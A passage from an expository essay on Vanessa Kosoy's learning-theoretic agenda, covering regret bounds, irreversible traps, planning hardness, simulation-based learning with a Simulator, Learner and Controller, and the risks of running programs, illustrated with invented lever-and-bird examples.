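The fees can outweigh the benefit of learning. In the lamp example, finding the fast program took 5,010 runs of the slow one. If the agent had to make those runs during rounds, at 0.18 each, the fees would total about 900 units of reward. An agent that knows the fast program earns 0.199 a day more than it would by betting unseen, so making up that loss would take more than twelve years. The benchmark policy already knows the true hypothesis and makes no runs just to find it. All the fees for exploration therefore count as regret, unless the agent can explore in spare time, in which case the bound must depend on how much spare time is available.

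Efficiency is also harder for a metacognitive agent, because deciding what to run next takes time that it could spend running something else. Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time, but its reward is not reduced for the time it takes.

The betting game allows a simple bound under strong assumptions. Suppose the agent has a list of $K$ hypotheses, each of which predicts the output of every program, and one of them is true. If all the remaining hypotheses agree about a program, the agent accepts their prediction. If they disagree, it runs the program and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each run eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the agent runs at most $K-1$ programs and its total regret is at most $0.05(K-1)$, however long it plays. With 1,000 hypotheses, its total regret is less than 50 units.

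The argument fails under realistic assumptions. A list of all 100-bit hypotheses has $2^{100}$ entries, too many to check, and a class like the passwords can force the agent to eliminate them one at a time. The true table of outputs will not be on the list, so the agent needs incomplete hypotheses, and a run cannot refute a hypothesis that makes no prediction about its output. If the agent waited until all its hypotheses agreed, it would keep running computations forever. If it trusted the most informative hypothesis, it would need random checks to catch wrong predictions of 0. A useful theorem would have to set the rate of those checks and show that the total reward lost to them is small compared with what the agent gains.

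## Planning when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that checks some programs at random loses a little reward with each check. It can lose much more by experimenting in the outside world, where some experiments are irreversible. The simplest example has two environments and one choice. In environment 1, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of +1 at every later step, and action B leads to one that gives −1. In environment 2, the two outcomes are swapped. The agent can never leave either state.

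If the agent takes A with probability $p$, its regret per step is $2(1-p)$ in environment 1 and $2p$ in environment 2. Whatever $p$ is, one of these is at least 1, so no regret bound can hold for a class that contains both environments, however patient the agent is. The agent finds out which environment it is in only when it can no longer use that knowledge, whereas a bird that tries a poor lever loses a few seeds and can use what it learned for the rest of its life.

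Exploring less and less often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that at step $n$, starting from the second step, a bird tries an unfamiliar lever with probability $1/n$. The sum $\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \dots$ is infinite, so the bird will certainly try the lever at some point, even if it is a trap. If the probability is $1/n^2$ instead, the bird has an even chance of never trying the lever, but then it is just as likely to miss a lever that is far better than the others. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind. If an agent is guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in every computable environment, including random ones, then under an assumption about the true environment, it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

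Posterior sampling has the same weakness. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out that it will almost certainly enter any trap if it runs for long enough. If an agent gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that an untested lever is the best one, then each time it draws a hypothesis from its posterior, it has a 1% chance of drawing that one and trying the lever. The 1% doesn't shrink while the agent leaves the lever alone, so the agent has a 99.3% chance of trying it within 500 draws.

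Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for environments with traps, provided the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor. Her algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. An agent without an advisor has to rely on its prior.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A Bayes-optimal policy exists even when there are traps. If the agent in the first example gives environment 1 a probability of 0.6, it should take A, which has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step. The agent may be unlucky, but no other policy has a higher expected reward under the agent's prior. Researchers can therefore keep Bayes-optimality as the standard when regret bounds fail. However, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even when every environment in the prior is small and deterministic.

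In an invented example, an agent walks down a corridor past 300 switches and must set each one up or down as it passes, without going back. The corridor has 1,000 equally likely versions. In each version, three particular settings open an exit, such as "switch 5 up", "switch 17 down" and "switch 200 up". If the agent makes any of them, it gets out and receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Otherwise, it stays locked in and receives nothing.

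Each version has only 302 states: 300 positions, "out" and "locked in". The value of a plan is the proportion of versions from which it escapes. To find out whether a single plan escapes from all 1,000, the agent has to solve an instance of the satisfiability problem, which is hard in general. An algorithm that always came within less than 0.001 of the best plan's value would also solve this problem, because the highest possible score below 1 is 0.999. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* reports a bound of the same form, in which the error that efficient algorithms can't avoid is at least proportional to one divided by the number of hypotheses.

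The trap is essential to this example. If the agent could return to the start of the corridor, it would set every switch up on its first walk and, if that failed, every switch down on its second. One of these plans must work, since every exit setting is either up or down, and the agent could then repeat it forever.

Planning also gets harder as the number of possible environments grows. With three deterministic environments, there are at most $2^3 = 8$ sets of environments that the agent could still consider possible, and it can work out the best plan backwards from the end. With 1,000 environments, there can be up to $2^{1000}$ such sets. The hardness results describe how the required computation grows as the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses increase together.

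An NP-hard problem can still have good approximate solutions. An agent that tosses a coin at every switch escapes with probability 7/8, because it fails only if it matches none of the three settings. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for the best approximation that an efficient planner can guarantee in general. It also asks whether the problem is even harder than NP, in which case a good approximation would be less likely. Kosoy also wants the planner to learn about as fast as an ordinary learner if there are no traps, and to lose only a little if there are only minor ones.

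### Experimenting on programs instead of the world

Kosoy proposes that the agent make its irreversible mistakes in simulation. The agent keeps a fixed prior $\zeta$ about the world as a program it can run (the quoted prior), and uses its computer to find out what the prior implies. In her simplified model, the agent can quickly compute $\zeta(h)$, the probabilities of the next observation after any history $h$. Planning is still hard, because with two actions and two observations per step, a 20-step plan has to cover $4^{20}$ histories, or about 1.1 trillion.

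The agent therefore treats each $\zeta(h)$ as a program it can form beliefs about, and looks for a simpler description of $\zeta$ that it can plan with. One candidate is a small machine whose state the agent can compute from the history. For each state and action, the machine gives a credal set for the next observation. The description is incomplete, but the agent can rely on what it guarantees. It might include a finite automaton that marks some actions as safe, with the guarantee that these actions never cause a lasting loss.

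Two algorithms divide the work:

| | Learning a description | Acting on the description |
|---|---|---|
| Where it gets its data | Simulated histories from the prior | The real world |
| What a mistake costs | Computing time | Reward, perhaps forever |
| Whether it must weigh exploring against earning reward | No | Yes, among the actions the description allows |
| What it produces | A simpler model of the prior | Actions |

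A small example, with invented numbers, puts a bird in one of three rooms. Each room has the same three levers, but they have different average rewards per step:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Lever A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lever B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Lever C | Trap: 0 forever | Trap: 0 forever | 1.0 |

Before it steps on any lever, the bird simulates many lives. In each one it draws a room from the prior, steps on various levers and records what happens. In 80% of the simulated lives in which it steps on C, the seeds stop forever. Stepping on A or B never stops them, however many lives the bird simulates. The bird arrives at the description "A and B are safe, one of them gives 0.7 and the other 0.4, and nothing is guaranteed after C".

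The second algorithm now faces an ordinary bandit with two levers. It tries A and B until it knows which is better, then stays with that one. Over a long life, the average rewards are:

| Policy | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|
| Step on C at once | 0.20 |
| Always step on A | 0.58 |
| Try A and B, keep the better one | 0.70 |
| Know the room from the start | 0.76 |

The third policy is also Bayes-optimal in the long run. Once the bird knows that A gives 0.7, it must be in Room 1 (with probability 2/3) or Room 3 (with probability 1/3). Stepping on C would then be worth only 1/3, so the bird is right to stay with A. If it is in Room 3, it loses 0.3 per step forever, and it could not learn that it is there through any amount of simulation.

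Because of this loss, the bird's Bayesian regret doesn't go to zero. Kosoy observes, however, that the regret depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. Suppose we combine Rooms 1 and 3 into a single hypothesis, in which A gives 0.7, B gives 0.4, and C is a gamble that pays off one time in three. The prior as a whole is unchanged, and so is the best policy for it. But the best policy for the combined hypothesis is to step on A, so the bird's regret now goes to zero. The bird can learn whether it is in Room 2, but it can only weigh the risk that C is a trap. Kosoy thinks that a prior with traps typically has many learnable divisions of this kind, and that theorists could study how fast an agent learns under each.

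### The opportunistic guarantee

The bird finished its simulations before it acted. In a more realistic version, both algorithms run in parallel, and the learning algorithm always simulates from the history so far. Suppose that Room 3 has a lamp above lever C, that the lamp has an even chance of lighting up at step 100, and that it never lights up in the other rooms. If it lights up, every simulation from then on takes place in Room 3, where C is never a trap. The bird adds C to its safe levers and earns 1.0 per step from then on. The reward per step that it can expect, as calculated before it enters the room, rises from 0.70 to 0.73.

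A description with a separate state for "the lamp is lit" would have covered this case from the start. But an agent can't prepare for everything that might happen. Just 100 events that may or may not occur can combine in $2^{100}$ ways. An agent that simulates from its actual history needs to study only the combination it has met.

Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee opportunistic. If the agent's posterior ever has a useful simpler description, the agent can find it and exploit it from then on. This is weaker than a regret bound, because the useful description may never appear or may appear only after the agent has fallen into a trap. But planning with the description is tractable even if planning with the full prior isn't, and whenever the agent can easily learn something about the world, it does.

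A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes how people do something similar. A theory that predicts a trap often predicts some harmless effect too, so a person can test the theory on that effect first. The reader compares this to poking an unidentified object with a stick.

Kosoy has also studied this way of discovering safe actions separately, calling it "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis specifies which actions are safe in each state. The agent chooses at random among the actions it knows are safe, learns from the results, and adds any action it can now recognize as safe. For example, if levers A and B both gave 0.4 in Room 3, the bird could recognize that room without touching C and would then know C was safe there. Kosoy argues that an efficient algorithm can check whether this procedure will succeed for a given prior. It is NP-hard to check whether an arbitrary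 prior with traps is learnable. With a rich prior, however, the agent can at best establish that a new action is approximately safe.

The two-algorithm scheme is only a sketch. Kosoy thinks an efficient algorithm probably exists for learning descriptions that are small machines satisfying suitable assumptions, but she has not proved it. She also hasn't defined what makes a description useful enough for the guarantee to apply. The scheme doesn't avoid NP-hardness. The agent could learn how often any particular plan escapes by simulating walks through the corridor, but there may be no simple description that points to the best plan, in which case the opportunistic guarantee doesn't help.

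### A Simulator, a Learner and a Controller

In Kosoy's more formal version of the idea, the agent has three modules. The Simulator is a computer that can run any program. The Learner decides which programs the Simulator should run and studies the results. The Controller is another computer, which deals with the outside world in real time by running a program that the Learner wrote.

The agent is first trained and then deployed. During training, which lasts $\tau$ steps, the Learner gradually writes the Controller's program while sending commands to the Simulator and receiving its reports. The Learner receives no observations from the outside world. During deployment, the Controller runs the finished program, which takes in observations and chooses actions. For the bird, the program might be "try A and B, keep the better one, and switch to C if the lamp lights up". The program can thus learn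 from experience even though the Learner is no longer running.

This design belongs to a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent's own observations a special place. A state of the universe is the set of counterpossible worlds that agree with the outputs of all the programs the universe has run. If the universe has run program P and P output 1, the set contains only worlds in which P outputs 1. The agent is itself a program, so the set can also record what the agent does. The agent's loss, a number between 0 and 1, depends on this state.

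The agent has a fixed prior $\xi$, which gives a credal set of universe states for each counterpossible world. It also has a class of hypotheses about programs, each a credal set $\Theta$ over $\Gamma$. Kosoy judges the agent only on whether it learns about programs, because traps make it impossible in general to learn which universe it is in.

Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the Learner's policy when the training phase lasts $\tau$ steps, and let $L_\tau(\pi)$ be the worst-case expected loss, under $\Theta$ and $\xi$, if the Learner follows $\mu$ for all shorter training phases and some policy $\pi$ for this one. In simplified notation, the learning condition for $\Theta$ is

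$$\sum_{\tau<N} \min_{\pi}\Big(L_\tau(\pi) + d(\pi, \mu(\tau))\Big) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi} L_\tau(\pi) + q_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\Big).$$

The distance $d$ between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, whatever the Simulator reports. The factor $q_\tau$ is the highest probability, under $\Theta$ and $\xi$, that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed $\mu$ so far. The error $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$ must go to zero as $N$ grows.

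As $N$ grows, the Learner's average loss over all training phase lengths up to $N$ must approach what it would have been if the Learner had known $\Theta$ from the start. Suppose the Learner needs at least 1,000 training steps to discover that lever C is usually a trap. If each shorter training phase leads to an avoidable loss of 0.5 and the rest lead to none, the total avoidable loss is 500, which averages to 0.0005 over a million lengths.

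The factor $q_\tau$ makes the condition stricter. If the agent exists in only 1% of universes, an allowance of $\varepsilon$ without the factor would let it lose up to $100\,\varepsilon$ in those universes. The factor requires its avoidable loss to be small there too.

Kosoy expects $\varepsilon$ to depend on how complex $\Theta$ is and on how long it takes to run the programs that would test it. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt. A hypothesis that gives a time limit within which such a program finishes is false, and testing one that gives no limit could take the agent arbitrarily long.

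### Why the Learner tosses coins

The Learner often has to estimate a property of a large collection of programs from a sample, such as how often a plan fails in a million different simulations. If it always checks the same 500, the hypothesis may allow a counterpossible world in which the plan succeeds in those 500 and fails in all the others, and Murphy will choose that world. If the Learner picks its 500 at random, Murphy has to settle the outcomes without knowing which simulations will be checked. As with the random tests of an automaton, if the plan fails in at least 1% of the simulations, the chance that the sample contains no failures is then less than 0.7%.

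Random sampling helps only if the agent may ignore such unlikely failures. But if the universe contains 1,000 copies of the agent that sample independently, about seven could draw a misleading sample, and a worst-case loss might depend entirely on those seven. The distance $d$ in the learning condition deals with this problem. A Learner that goes wrong with probability 0.007 is within 0.007 of a policy that never goes wrong, so its score is at most 0.007 worse than that policy's.

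Kosoy admits that this departs from updateless decision theory. She defends it with a principle from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. By extension, she thinks the agent should be judged on its decisions rather than on the exact probabilities with which it makes them.

The condition also treats computational time one step at a time. It evaluates the policy for a training phase of $\tau$ steps with the policies for shorter phases held fixed, and ignores the effect on longer phases. Suppose a predictor worked out what the agent would do after ten steps of training and used the answer to decide how to treat every better-trained version of it. An agent that planned across all lengths of training would face this trap when it knew almost nothing about programs. Excluding such effects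 avoids traps in computational time, but Kosoy's agent may give up rewards that it could have gained by committing early (as in logical counterfactual mugging, when the predictor keeps reusing one program).

The learning condition is a goal, and Kosoy gives neither an algorithm that meets it nor a formula for $\varepsilon$. She does assert that an agent with ample computing resources can learn hypotheses about computable mathematics in the limit.

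### Whether running programs is harmless

All of this assumes that the agent can run any number of programs without doing harm. Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of side effect that the learning condition ignores. A computation can affect the world physically, for example if a program finds a way to attack other systems. It may also be wrong to run a simulation detailed enough to contain beings that suffer, even if the simulation affects nothing else, a possibility known as mindcrime.

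Her main reason for ignoring side effects is that the agent could hardly learn otherwise. Learning about programs requires almost unlimited experimentation, and if any run could be a trap, the agent would face the same problem with programs as with levers. So the theory needs the assumption, but that doesn't make the assumption true. Even a low risk per program adds up, because the agent runs so many. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of such harm over a million runs is about 63%.

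Kosoy gives three reasons to expect little physical harm in her design. During training, the agent receives no observations from outside, so a program inside it is unlikely to learn how to attack anything. During deployment, the danger comes from the program the Controller runs, and the learning condition accounts for that program's effects. Finally, the designer can give the agent a way to modify itself to become safer, though she thinks the prior would need careful shaping for this to work.

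The argument from isolation is the weakest of these. The Learner has to simulate plans under a prior about the physical universe, and a prior good enough for planning may describe computers, networks and the people who use them. A program could learn a lot from such simulations without any observations from outside. Isolation also would not prevent mindcrime, which would happen inside the Simulator.

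The two-phase design also assumes that the agent can delay acting without harm. A bird that will starve within an hour can't spend a week on simulations, but the learning condition doesn't penalize it for the delay.

### Whether the agent can trust its computer

If the Simulator's reports are wrong, the Learner will learn falsehoods about programs. Kosoy assumes that the reports are correct and doesn't try to show that the agent would notice errors. This assumption is part of the learning condition, which applies only to copies of the Learner that are connected to the Simulator as specified. The condition wouldn't apply to a copy connected to a machine that returned false outputs. Kosoy also assumes that the Controller faithfully carries out its program, because otherwise the agent's actions and observations would lose their intended meaning.

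Ordinary engineering can reduce random faults. If a computer returns a wrong output once in a thousand runs, and the errors are independent, taking the majority output of three runs reduces the error rate to about three in a million. Repetition doesn't help against a fault that gives the same wrong answer each time, or against a person who tampers with the machine.

Kosoy also assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that any program that halts will finish quickly once the training phase is long enough. She doesn't say under what conditions this holds. The assumption guarantees nothing for an agent with a fixed computer and a fixed deadline.

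### Whether the prior is good enough

Better computation doesn't make the bird safer if its prior is badly wrong. Suppose the bird is in Room 1, but its prior gives Rooms 1 and 2 a probability of 0.1 each and Room 3 a probability of 0.8. It tries A and B, finds that A gives 0.7, and concludes that it is in Room 3 with probability 8/9. Lever C now seems worth about 0.89, so the bird steps on it and never gets another seed. Simulations couldn't have corrected this estimate, because they come from the same prior, and C works perfectly in eight out of nine of them. The bird still meets the learning condition, because it has correctly learned what its prior implies.

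Kosoy accepts that no algorithm can avoid every trap in every environment, as the first example in this section shows, so an agent must start with some knowledge about its world. She argues that successful agents usually start from a safe policy. An individual person learns one from other people. Human civilization got part of its safe policy from inborn instincts, and both civilization and evolution benefit because random actions rarely cause irreversible damage on a global scale. She suggests that an AI could imitate people, or choose at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one.

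A broader prior would be less likely to exclude the true environment. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable environment, but it is uncomputable, so it doesn't fit Kosoy's simplified model, in which the agent computes $\zeta(h)$ quickly. A prior over a short list of small environments does fit, but it is much more likely to leave out the true one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* only speculates about how an agent might learn from a prior that it can't sample efficiently.

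The bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives more protection against a trap than any of these proposals, because the agent can ask an advisor before it steps on lever C. The protection is only as good as the advisor's judgement. The theorem also covers only an agent that learns from the world and its advisor but has no computer to query.
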